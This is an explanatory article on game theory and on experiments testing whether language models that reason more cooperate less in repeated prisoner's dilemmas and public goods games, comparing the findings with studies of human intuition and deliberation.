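# Why more reasoning may fail to produce mutual cooperation between language models in repeated games

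## What are repeated dilemmas, and what counts as more reasoning?

A repeated dilemma is a game of many rounds in which a player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Social scientists have used such games since the 1950s to study cooperation between people, and researchers now run them with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Several experiments suggest that more reasoning can make models cooperate less, although one might expect it to help them notice that mutual cooperation (both players cooperating round after round) pays more in the long run. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, for example, Li and Shirado (2025) found that groups cooperate less as more of their members are models trained to reason. Other experiments found no effect or more cooperation.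 Interpreting any of these results requires knowing what the game rewards and exactly what the experimenters changed to make a model reason more.

### Two dilemmas in numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the standard two-player dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the following payoffs for each round in his computer tournaments around 1980, with the player's own points listed first and the partner's second.

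| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) gave language models the same payoffs in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. Affonso (2026) also used them in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a comparison of 25 models.

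If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more either way, but two players who both defect get 1 point each when they could have had 3. In the repeated game, the payoffs must also ensure that two players who take turns exploiting each other do no better than two who cooperate. Here, taking turns averages 2.5 points a round for each player, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

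The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In Li and Shirado's version, each of four players starts a round with 100 points and either puts them all into a common pot or keeps them. The game doubles the pot and shares it equally among the four. Each contribution therefore returns 50 points to every player, so the contributor loses 50 points on it whatever the others do. Each player finishes with 200 points if all four contribute and 100 if nobody does. A player who keeps her points while the other three contribute gets 250, and a lone contributor gets 50 while the rest get 150. In a group, unlike in a pair, a player who stops contributing to punish one free-rider also deprives every other member of 50 points, including those who cooperated.

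### How the prospect of another round makes cooperation pay

Repetition matters because a player can respond to a partner's defection in later rounds. How much those rounds count depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that another follows. In one of their two settings, Singh and colleagues ended the game after each round with probability 0.05, so δ was 0.95 and the average game lasted 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 rounds. A player who earns x points in every round can expect a total of x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ) points.

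Take a partner who plays grim trigger, a rule that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 points at once and then 1 point a round, because the partner never cooperates again. Cooperation does at least as well if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments with people, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) give the general form of this threshold and point out that no punishment is stronger than grim trigger's. So if δ is below 1/2, no threat of later defection can keep a self-interested player cooperating in every round.

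Tit-for-tat is milder than grim trigger. It cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so a player who defects once can return to mutual cooperation after one bad round. That player earns 5 points for defecting, 0 in the next round while tit-for-tat copies the defection, and 3 a round after that. Steady cooperation would have earned 3 in each of the first two rounds. Defecting once therefore gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, which happens only with probability δ, making the expected loss 3δ. A single defection followed by a return to cooperation gives no expected gain if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3. Defecting forever earns the same against tit-for-tat as against grim trigger, so 2/3 is the threshold that matters for a player facing tit-for-tat.

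When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, the best course depends on which rule the partner follows. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation earns an expected 7.5 points against either grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Permanent defection earns only 6.5 against grim trigger, but alternating between defecting and cooperating earns about 7.8 against tit-for-tat. When δ is above 2/3, cooperation is best against both rules, but how much a player loses by defecting still depends on the rule. At δ = 0.95, one defection loses 0.85 of a point against tit-for-tat, provided the player then goes back to cooperating, and 36 of an expected 60 points against grim trigger. A player that does not know the partner's rule cannot work out how much it will lose by defecting, however good its arithmetic.

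### When the players know which round is the last

All of this assumes that nobody knows when the game will end. If both players know that it lasts exactly ten rounds, they can reason backward from the last one, which game theorists call backward induction. Both defect in round ten because there are no later rounds to affect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they know that nothing they do then will change round ten, and they defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both defect from the start.

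Permanent defection by both players is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. It is subgame-perfect if this holds from every possible point in the game, including points the players never reach. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a game in which language models take turns giving up a small payoff so that a changing partner receives a larger one.

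People do not play like this in long games of fixed length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they behave much as they do in games with no known end, until the last few rounds. Part of the explanation may be that the argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, and to stay certain even after the other has cooperated nine times in a row. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed that if a player gives some probability to the partner being a tit-for-tat player, there are equilibria in which both defect only near the end.

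Language models vary a great deal on this point. In Affonso's ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9 per cent of final rounds, far above the 10 to 20 per cent that Affonso gives as typical for people. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7 per cent in every round, as backward induction predicts, though a model that considered only the current round would make the same moves.

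A third arrangement is to leave the horizon vague. Li and Shirado ran their repeated public goods game for ten rounds but did not tell the models in advance that it would repeat, saying only that "future interactions are uncertain". A model told only this has no δ to compare with a threshold and no known last round to reason back from, so it is hard to call its defection a miscalculation.

### Why better calculation does not settle the matter

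Even when the horizon is clear and δ is high, mutual cooperation is only one of the possible outcomes. Under the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough (here, if δ is high enough), an equilibrium exists for almost any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player at least the 1 point a round it can secure by itself.

Permanent mutual defection is among these equilibria, whatever the value of δ. Against a partner who will always defect, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 and doesn't change the partner's later moves. Two models that calculate perfectly could therefore settle at 3 points a round or at 1, and in either case neither could do better by changing only its own play. A player can find both equilibria by calculation, but to choose between them it needs some belief about what its partner will do.

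That belief need not be very hopeful if the game is long. Suppose the partner follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. By the same payoff calculation as before, a player earns at least as much from grim trigger as from always defecting if p is at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). At δ = 0.6 this threshold is one half. Dal Bó and Fréchette use one half as a benchmark, calling cooperation "risk dominant" when grim trigger does better than always defecting against a partner equally likely to follow either rule. At δ = 0.95 the threshold falls below 3 per cent. Real partners can follow other rules, so the figure is only a guide. Still, a model that defects throughout a game of that length gives up a lot of expected points unless it is almost sure that its partner will never cooperate.

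Among people, a favourable δ makes cooperation more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants, most of whom played the whole repeated game several times with the same payoffs. In the first game, 51 per cent opened with cooperation where an equilibrium could support it, against 34 per cent where none could. By the seventh game, the figures were 49 and 14 per cent. With experience, people learned to cooperate less often where no equilibrium could support it, but about half still opened with defection where one could, so a language model's failure to reach the better equilibrium would not be unusual by human standards.

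### Four ways to make a model reason more

Experimenters have set reasoning depth, meaning how much a model reasons before a choice, in four ways, and which one they use affects what they can conclude from a result.

The simplest way to get more reasoning is to prompt an ordinary model for a chain of thought, which is reasoning it writes out before choosing. Li and Shirado asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a list with a set number of reasoning steps followed by a conclusion, and asked again whenever the list had the wrong number of steps. This method keeps the model the same and measures the amount of reasoning by the number of steps. But the wording of the prompt changes along with the reasoning, and requiring a fixed number of steps may lead a model to fill them with considerations it would not otherwise have raised.

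A reasoning model needs no such request, because its developer has trained it to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. In Li and Shirado's games, o1 took an average of 25.89 seconds to respond, compared with 1.85 seconds for GPT-4o.

Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns extended reasoning on or off. Li and Shirado tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ways, allowing up to 6,144 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of reasoning when the mode was on.

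Many newer models have an adjustable effort level. OpenAI's developer guide lists levels that run, depending on the model, from "none" to "max", and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five, from "low" to "max". These levels influence how much a model reasons but don't fix the amount. At the low setting, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, which may well include a choice between two options, so experimenters have to count tokens to know how much a model reasoned. In some recent models, the effort level is the only control over reasoning. Anthropic says thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.1, so experiments with that model can't include an "off" condition for comparison.

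Comparing a reasoning model with a different, non-reasoning one is the weakest of these designs, because developers may also have trained the two on different data and rewarded different conduct. Li and Shirado acknowledge that they assume the paired models in each family share their foundations, based on their close release dates. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) uses a 20-round prisoner's dilemma to compare older models that mostly answer in a single pass, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with newer models that reason first. A gap between the two groups could come from the reasoning or from anything else developers changed between generations.

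Affonso's results suggest that these other changes can be very large. The cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Both newer models can reason before they answer, so reasoning alone can hardly explain why the rates moved in opposite directions. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning capability did. The closest pairing in the data, Gemini 2.5 Flash and its thinking version, differed by only two percentage points, at 28.5 and 26.5 per cent.

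### Partners and cooperation rates

Results also depend on the model's partner. In self-play, copies of the same model play each other, so a change in reasoning depth affects both sides at once. If cooperation falls, the total doesn't show whether the model has become more willing to defect first or slower to forgive. A scripted opponent follows a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat and does not learn, so one side of the game stays constant and the experimenter can compute the best reply. Singh and colleagues tested their models against 240 scripted rules and in self-play. Affonso did both and added games between different models. A model that plays well against a script may still fail to reach mutual cooperation with another model, because each then faces a partner whose behavior may change during the game.

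Most of these experiments report a cooperation rate, which is the share of all choices across rounds and runs that are cooperative. Very different games can have the same rate. For example, the rate is 50% if two players take turns exploiting each other, and they then average 2.5 points a round. It is also 50% if half the pairs always cooperate and the other half always defect, but the average is then 2 points. Dal Bó and Fréchette work mainly with opening moves, because later choices depend on earlier ones and games that end at random differ in length. They also track how often both players cooperate in the final round, which cannot be determined from an average over individual choices.

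## Do groups of reasoning models cooperate less over repeated rounds?

Two experiments from 2025 had groups of language models play repeated public goods games, and in both, reasoning models contributed less than the other models. Li and Shirado found that groups of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed far less than groups of its GPT-4o. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found lower contributions from three OpenAI reasoning models than from four ordinary models, although the reasoning models varied widely. The models in both experiments date from 2024 or 2025.

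### One decision with more and more reasoning

Li and Shirado first gave GPT-4o (released in May 2024) a single round of their four-player game, 100 times in each condition. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 per cent of trials. When it had to go through five or six reasoning steps first, the cooperation rate fell by about 60 per cent. Requiring more steps did not bring the rate back up, and with 15 steps it was 33 per cent. In another condition, they showed the model its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again, which lowered the rate by 57.7 per cent.

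A player who cares only about its own points should keep them if there is just one round. The prompt described the options and stated that everything else, including future interaction, was uncertain. It did not specify that there was just one round or tell GPT-4o to care only about its own points, so the model had to fill in an objective. In the one five-step list that Li and Shirado describe, the last step was "accounting for uncertainty and maximizing self-interest". If that list is typical, asking for steps changed the model's objective as well as how carefully it worked out the consequences. A single example can't show how often this happened.

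### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado then compared five reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same developers. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them all to the partner, who receives double. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none and can't influence the decision. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials and the average share of its points it gave away as dictator. The non-reasoning model comes first in each pair.

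| Pair, with year of first release | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024), o1 (2024) | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024), Flash Thinking (2024) | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), R1 (2025) | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), thinking mode off and on | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 41%, 32% |
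| Qwen3-30B (2025), thinking mode off and on | 100, 0 | 64, 0 | 50%, 10% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair and every game, but the size of the drop varied greatly between models. The last two pairs give the clearest comparison because each compares a model with itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, turning on thinking mode made Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperate four fewer times out of 100, while Qwen3-30B went from cooperating every time to never cooperating.

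Non-reasoning models can also defect. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of its 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96, but only 8.3 per cent of the time in Affonso's ten-round games, which used different payoffs and a different prompt. The high starting rates in the table are partly due to Li and Shirado's particular games and wording, and a model that starts lower has less room to fall.

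Li and Shirado also tested whether models would pay to punish, since punishment helps sustain cooperation among people. In one game, a model that had given 50 points and received nothing could pay 6 points to take 30 from its partner. All five reasoning models did so less often than their counterparts. The results were mixed when the model was instead a bystander who had seen one player take from another. GPT-4o punished in 98 trials and o1 in 59, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking on punished every time, slightly more often than their counterparts. These differences cannot account for what happened in the repeated game, because players there could punish only by keeping their points.

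### Ten rounds in groups of four

For the repeated game, Li and Shirado used only GPT-4o and o1. They formed groups with zero to four o1 players and ran 100 ten-round games with each mix. After every round, they showed the players what everyone had chosen and earned.

Groups of four GPT-4o players kept contributing almost every time, while groups of four o1 players cooperated about 20 per cent of the time throughout. Over ten rounds, the GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points and the o1 groups 740. These figures only make sense as the whole group's gain over its endowment, the points it received to play with. Full cooperation adds 400 points a round, or 4,000 in all, so the GPT-4o players contributed about 98 per cent of the time and the o1 players 18.5 per cent. With endowments included, the groups would have finished with 7,932 and 4,740 points.

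The mixed groups show how a player can gain while its group loses. In groups of two GPT-4o players and two o1 players, GPT-4o cooperated 95 per cent of the time in the first round and o1 20 per cent. If those rates held in every mix, the average first-round points for each player would be as follows.

| Group | Each GPT-4o player | Each o1 player |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-4o | 195 | – |
| Three GPT-4o, one o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 |
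| Two GPT-4o, two o1 | 120 | 195 |
| One GPT-4o, three o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 |
| Four o1 | – | 120 |

An o1 player always scores 75 points more than the GPT-4o players in its group, but replacing a GPT-4o player with an o1 player lowers the score of each of the other three players by 37.5 points. A lone o1 player therefore does better than anyone in an all-GPT-4o group. If there are two o1 players, each does no better than a player in an all-GPT-4o group, even if the GPT-4o players don't react to them.

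In mixed groups, GPT-4o's cooperation declined over the rounds, and it declined faster when there were more o1 players. o1 cooperated slightly more in these groups than in all-o1 groups. The evenly mixed groups began with a cooperation rate of 57.5 per cent and ended below 50. As contributions fell, o1 had less to take advantage of, and Li and Shirado report that repeated interaction eroded any advantage it had over members of all-GPT-4o groups.

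Earning more than its groupmates doesn't show that o1 played well. Everyone in a group receives the same share of the pot, so in any round a player who keeps its points finishes exactly 100 points ahead of one who contributes. A script that never contributed would also have earned more than GPT-4o in every mixed group. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prove a similar result for a different group game, where whoever contributes less can expect to earn more than the others, whatever the group achieves. A better test compares o1's earnings with what it could have earned by choosing differently, which depends on how the others would have responded in later rounds.

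### What the players knew about later rounds

The players could not have worked this out from their instructions, which did not mention that the game would repeat. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado explain that they left this out to avoid the familiar drop in cooperation near a known last round, and because they worried that the models might have learned from the research literature that cooperation is optimal in repeated games. After each round, the prompt included a notice of another round with the same group, so from the second round on the players could tell that the game was repeated, but they never had a continuation probability.

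If all four players followed grim trigger, in which any defection makes everyone defect from then on, o1 would earn 200 points a round by contributing. Defecting would earn it 250 points once and 100 a round afterward, so contributing would do at least as well if δ were at least 1/3. That threshold is lower than the 1/2 needed in the two-player game with Axelrod's payoffs.

But in a group the player has to count on three others. Suppose that each of them, independently, follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise never contributes. Contributing in the first round costs 50 points. It leads to lasting cooperation, worth an extra 100 points in every later round, only if all three follow grim trigger, which has probability p³. Contributing therefore pays if

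p³ × 100δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 50, or p³ ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

At δ = 0.95, p has to be at least about 30 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for a pair with Axelrod's payoffs. On these assumptions, a player who expected the others to cooperate about as often as o1 does (20 per cent of the time) would have no reason to start contributing, even if it knew the game would last 20 rounds on average. Rules other than grim trigger would give different thresholds, but one free-rider can still spoil cooperation for everyone.

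So the experiment shows only that o1 players rarely began to cooperate without being told more, and that ten rounds of poor results did not lead them to try cooperating. It does not test whether a reasoning model recognises the value of a game it knows will continue.

### Groups that can reward and punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let players respond to this difficulty by rewarding and punishing one another. Each group consisted of seven copies of one model and played 15 rounds. At the start of every round, each player joined one of two institutions, only one of which allowed sanctions. It then received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to its institution's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. Members of the sanctioning institution could then spend up to 20 further tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave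 the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

Including the tokens set aside for sanctions, each player earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed. Free-riding was more tempting than in Li and Shirado's game. If all seven players were in the same institution, a contributor got back only 0.23 of each token, whereas Li and Shirado's players got back half of each point. Players saw the results of the last five rounds, but the researchers shuffled the other players' labels each round, so nobody could track a particular free-rider from round to round.

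Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the games between January and March 2025. The four non-reasoning models and the o1 models are from 2024, and o3-mini is from January 2025. In the table, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning institution | Free-riding | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
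| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 63% | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 55% | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 46% | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 46% | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 27% | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the groups into four patterns by how their contributions changed over the 15 rounds. All four non-reasoning models were "increasingly cooperative", reaching high contributions and keeping them up. Only o1-mini was "increasingly defecting", with contributions that eventually fell to zero as its players left the sanctioning institution. At low and medium effort, o3-mini showed "no change" and kept contributing about half its tokens whatever happened. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were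 "unstable" and swung between cooperation and defection. Because of the cost, the researchers ran each of these two only once, so either result could be due to one unusual game.

The average for the five reasoning rows is 48 per cent, about half of Llama's 94. The paper's subtitle calls all of them free-riders, but that label fits o1-mini much better than o3-mini. A player that contributes ten tokens every round gives up possible earnings without exploiting anyone.

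Higher contributions did not always bring higher earnings either. Each token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so o3-mini at high effort should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round. It earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. The difference must come from punishment, which destroys four tokens for every one spent on it. GPT-4o, which practically never punished, earned the most per round. Every model rewarded more than it punished. The human participants in the 2006 experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues modelled their game did the reverse, though they also contributed a lot, 18.3 tokens out of 20 on average.

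Two features of the experiment make it hard to blame reasoning itself. First, in the table's only comparison within the same model, contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 46 to 55 to 63 per cent. This is the opposite of the main finding, though the last figure comes from a single run. Second, the researchers asked every model to give a written reason with each decision. GPT-4o did so and still never free-rode, so writing something down before choosing evidently isn't enough to make it defect. In Li and Shirado's game, however, writing out 15 steps had reduced its cooperation rate to 33 per cent. The length of the reasoning, the demand for a fixed number of steps or the game itself could explain the difference.

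The models' written reasons differ between the patterns. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons given for decisions about contributions. It found arguments for fostering cooperation in 91.5 per cent of the increasingly cooperative models' reasons and 28.1 per cent of o1-mini's. Free-riding appeared as a justification in 0.1 per cent of the cooperative models' reasons and 28.3 per cent of o1-mini's. Llama wrote that its contribution might "influence others' decisions regarding rewards and punishments", which is an argument about later consequences. o1-mini wrote that it could maximise its payoff in the institution without sanctions by contributing nothing. But these percentages can't show that the arguments produced the choices, because a model that contributes will tend to give reasons for contributing.

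To check whether the contrast depended on their settings, the researchers reran Llama and o1-mini once under each of several changes. Llama contributed between 86 and 95 per cent of its tokens throughout. o1-mini's results varied more. It contributed half its tokens when the endowment was 10 instead of 20, and its free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent when the prompt described the game as a community project. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 means that a contributor loses less on each token and the group gains more, yet o1-mini's contributions dropped from 27 to 7 per cent. With one run per setting, the drop may be chance, but one would not expect it from a player that weighs gains and losses carefully.

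### Paying before anything comes back

In both experiments, a contribution returned something to everyone in the same round. Many joint projects return nothing until they are finished, and *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026) studies a game with this delay. The group must contribute during a first phase that returns nothing, and it profits only if it reaches the second phase. A player that considers only the current round would never contribute in the first phase.

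The study compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with Meta's Llama3-8B, two small models from 2024. Qwen tended to free-ride and its groups became deadlocked, while Llama's groups reached the profitable phase. Mixed groups were more likely to escape the deadlock. Vague appeals to work together did little, but letting players announce exactly how much they would contribute helped considerably, because the others could check the number against what players then contributed.

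The study presents Qwen as the model with high reasoning capability and Llama as the more intuitive one, and concludes that intelligence does not guarantee cooperation. But neither is a reasoning model in the sense used here, and they come from different developers, so they differ in many other ways. The result is a useful example of a group failing to invest in its own future, but it provides little evidence about whether reasoning before each choice causes that failure.

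### Do people give less when they stop to think?

Li and Shirado took their title from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012), which reported ten studies in which people who decided faster cooperated more. In some of the studies, participants had to either decide within ten seconds or wait before deciding, and those who had to decide quickly gave more. Rand and his colleagues inferred that people are intuitively cooperative and that reflection makes them more self-interested. On this view, GPT-4o and o1 show the same pattern as people.

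The human pattern is in doubt. A *Registered replication report* (2017) combined 21 replications of one of the ten studies, using an analysis fixed in advance. Participants under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, whereas in the original data they had contributed 8.6 points more. When the analysis included only participants who obeyed the time limits, as in the original study, those under time pressure contributed 10.37 points more. But 65.9 per cent of the people under time pressure had failed to answer in time, and excluding them leaves people who naturally decide fast and may be more generous for other reasons. The *Registered replication report* concludes that the results are consistent with this selection effect and no effect of time pressure.

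Defenders of the original finding can reply that an experiment hardly tests the effect of hurry if two thirds of people ignore the time limit. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) was designed to solve that problem and found more cooperation under time pressure. It presents this as the first independent evidence of the effect, noting that 12 earlier studies by unaffiliated groups had found none. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019) then found no significant effect. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) objected that people in earlier studies could think for as long as they liked while reading the instructions. When Capraro and Cococcioni started the clock on the instruction screen, cooperation went down.

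Part of the disagreement may come from the task. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021), people who decided within five seconds contributed 13.5 percentage points more when contributing meant paying into a common fund than when it meant leaving money in one. The difference nearly disappeared among people who took longer than ten seconds.

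*A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (2019) reports what may be the most relevant human result for repeated games. In a meta-analysis, deliberation reduced "pure" cooperation, which brings the giver nothing, but did not appear to reduce strategic cooperation, which can benefit the giver later. If that is right, people who think longer would still cooperate in a repeated game when they saw that it would benefit them. The analogy with people would then fit GPT-4o's decline in a single round better than o1's low contributions over ten rounds.

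Li and Shirado acknowledge that the human evidence is mixed. To explain the models' results, they tentatively suggest that training with human feedback encourages generous answers, while reasoning techniques have roots in programs for games like poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They did not test this idea, and it does not explain why thinking mode made so little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

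### Models from 2026

Neither group experiment seems to have been repeated on models from late 2026. In 2024, chatbots cooperated more than reasoning models did, but newer experiments of other kinds suggest that this difference may not hold for more recent models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning, and the newer reasoning models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* cooperated readily with generous partners.

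The closest recent test of groups is a ten-round game run by Huynh and colleagues with models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players with 40 units each must contribute a total of 120, or they risk losing everything they have kept. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Two of the five ran without reasoning, and the researchers did not vary reasoning in the others, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. Cooperation is also easier in this game than in an ordinary public goods game, because if the risk of loss is at least one half, contributing an equal share is a best reply when the other five players do the same, even if the game is played only once.

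In their zero-risk condition, a contribution cannot benefit the player who makes it, yet four of the five models still contributed. Replacing words like "must" and "disaster" with neutral ones didn't change this. Most models contributed less when told that only their own final cash payoff mattered. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a ten-round, four-player public goods game, where an instruction to maximise final earnings left contributions near zero.

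A stated goal can therefore produce much the same decline that Li and Shirado got when they left the goal open and asked GPT-4o for reasoning steps. If o1 treats maximising its own points as the goal more often than GPT-4o does, the two models would differ in the same way even if they were equally good at predicting later rounds. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to tell all players the same goal and δ, and vary only how much they reason.

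## What happens when the same models play without written reasoning?

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, in which seven open-weight models played four repeated games in self-play. One prompt asked for a chain of thought of up to 500 words before each choice, and the other asked for only the action. Both prompts gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and set the goal of maximising total long-run payoff, neither of which Li and Shirado had specified.

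Liu and colleagues also varied the history window, the number of past rounds a model can see when it chooses. They tested models from 2023 to 2025 with nine windows from 0 to 80 rounds and ran each combination three times. When the models wrote a chain of thought, longer windows lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game pairs, an effect the researchers call the "memory curse". Cooperation generally fell less without a chain of thought, and they conclude that written reasoning amplifies the effect.

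### Four games with a long future

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 200 points a round if both cooperate and 100 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 300 and the cooperator gets nothing. Their public goods game has three players, and each point a player contributes returns half a point to every player.

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower claim, and then the player who claimed more loses 2 points to the other. Claiming 4 against a partner who claims 5 therefore earns 6. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

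The trust game gives its two players different payoffs. Both get 10 points for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection. If only the first player defects, it gets 20 and the second gets nothing. If only the second defects, it gets 6 and the first gets 2. So the second player has no reason to exploit a cooperative partner, but if its partner defects, it gets 4 points less by cooperating than by defecting.

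At δ = 0.99, grim trigger can sustain cooperation in all four games, since the most demanding one requires only δ ≥ 5/8. By the same calculation as for Axelrod's payoffs, cooperation is worth trying in this prisoner's dilemma if there is at least about a 1 per cent chance that the partner follows grim trigger.

A game that really ended with probability 0.01 after each round would last 100 rounds on average and reach round 500 less than 1 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues report cooperation rates over 500 rounds, so the games seem to have run to that length regardless of the prompt.

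### Longer windows, less cooperation

With a chain of thought, the models usually cooperated most when they could see only a few past rounds. Between windows of 2 and 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92.1 to 20.6 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 92.7 to 7.3 per cent in the trust game, and Llama-4-Scout-17B's fell from 82.6 to 45.8 per cent in the public goods game.

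The drop averaged 42 points across the 18 affected pairs, ranging from 85 points (GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game) to 3 (Mistral-7B in the same game). In the other ten pairs, cooperation stayed at 90 per cent or higher at windows of 2 or more. Most models had games in both groups. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every window except zero.

A follow-up, *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), found a similar but smaller effect in other models. It compared seven families of small open models at three stages of training. Widening the window from 2 to 40 rounds lowered cooperation on average by about 1 point in base models, which have only learned to predict text, by 8 points after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and by 11 after further training on preferences or rewards.

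Liu and colleagues compare the effect with a result from human participants. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, showed participants between zero and four past encounters, and cooperation peaked at an intermediate number. The resemblance is loose, because even four encounters is far shorter than the windows at which cooperation collapsed in most of the models.

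### With and without a chain of thought

Averaging the published rates over all 28 pairs gives the following comparison.

| History window | With chain of thought | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 52% |
| 2 | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 62% | 66% |
| 40 | 53% | 62% |
| 80 | 50% | 60% |

Cooperation also falls as the window grows when the models play without written reasoning. As the window goes from 2 to 80, cooperation drops by 15 points without a chain of thought and by 27 with one. Written reasoning therefore makes the decline steeper but can't be its whole cause.

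The table omits the window of 3 because the figures without reasoning look like an error there. Gemma-3-12B contributes 79 per cent of the time in the public goods game at that window, but never at any other.

The averages hide large differences between models and games. The next table shows each cooperation rate (in per cent) at a window of 80, first without a chain of thought and then with one.

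| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100, 100 | 0, 53.0 | 100, 35.3 | 0.1, 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.3, 20.6 | 13.8, 5.2 | 10.8, 2.7 | 20.6, 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100, 100 | 9.0, 4.0 | 15.7, 12.6 | 1.6, 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 6.9 |
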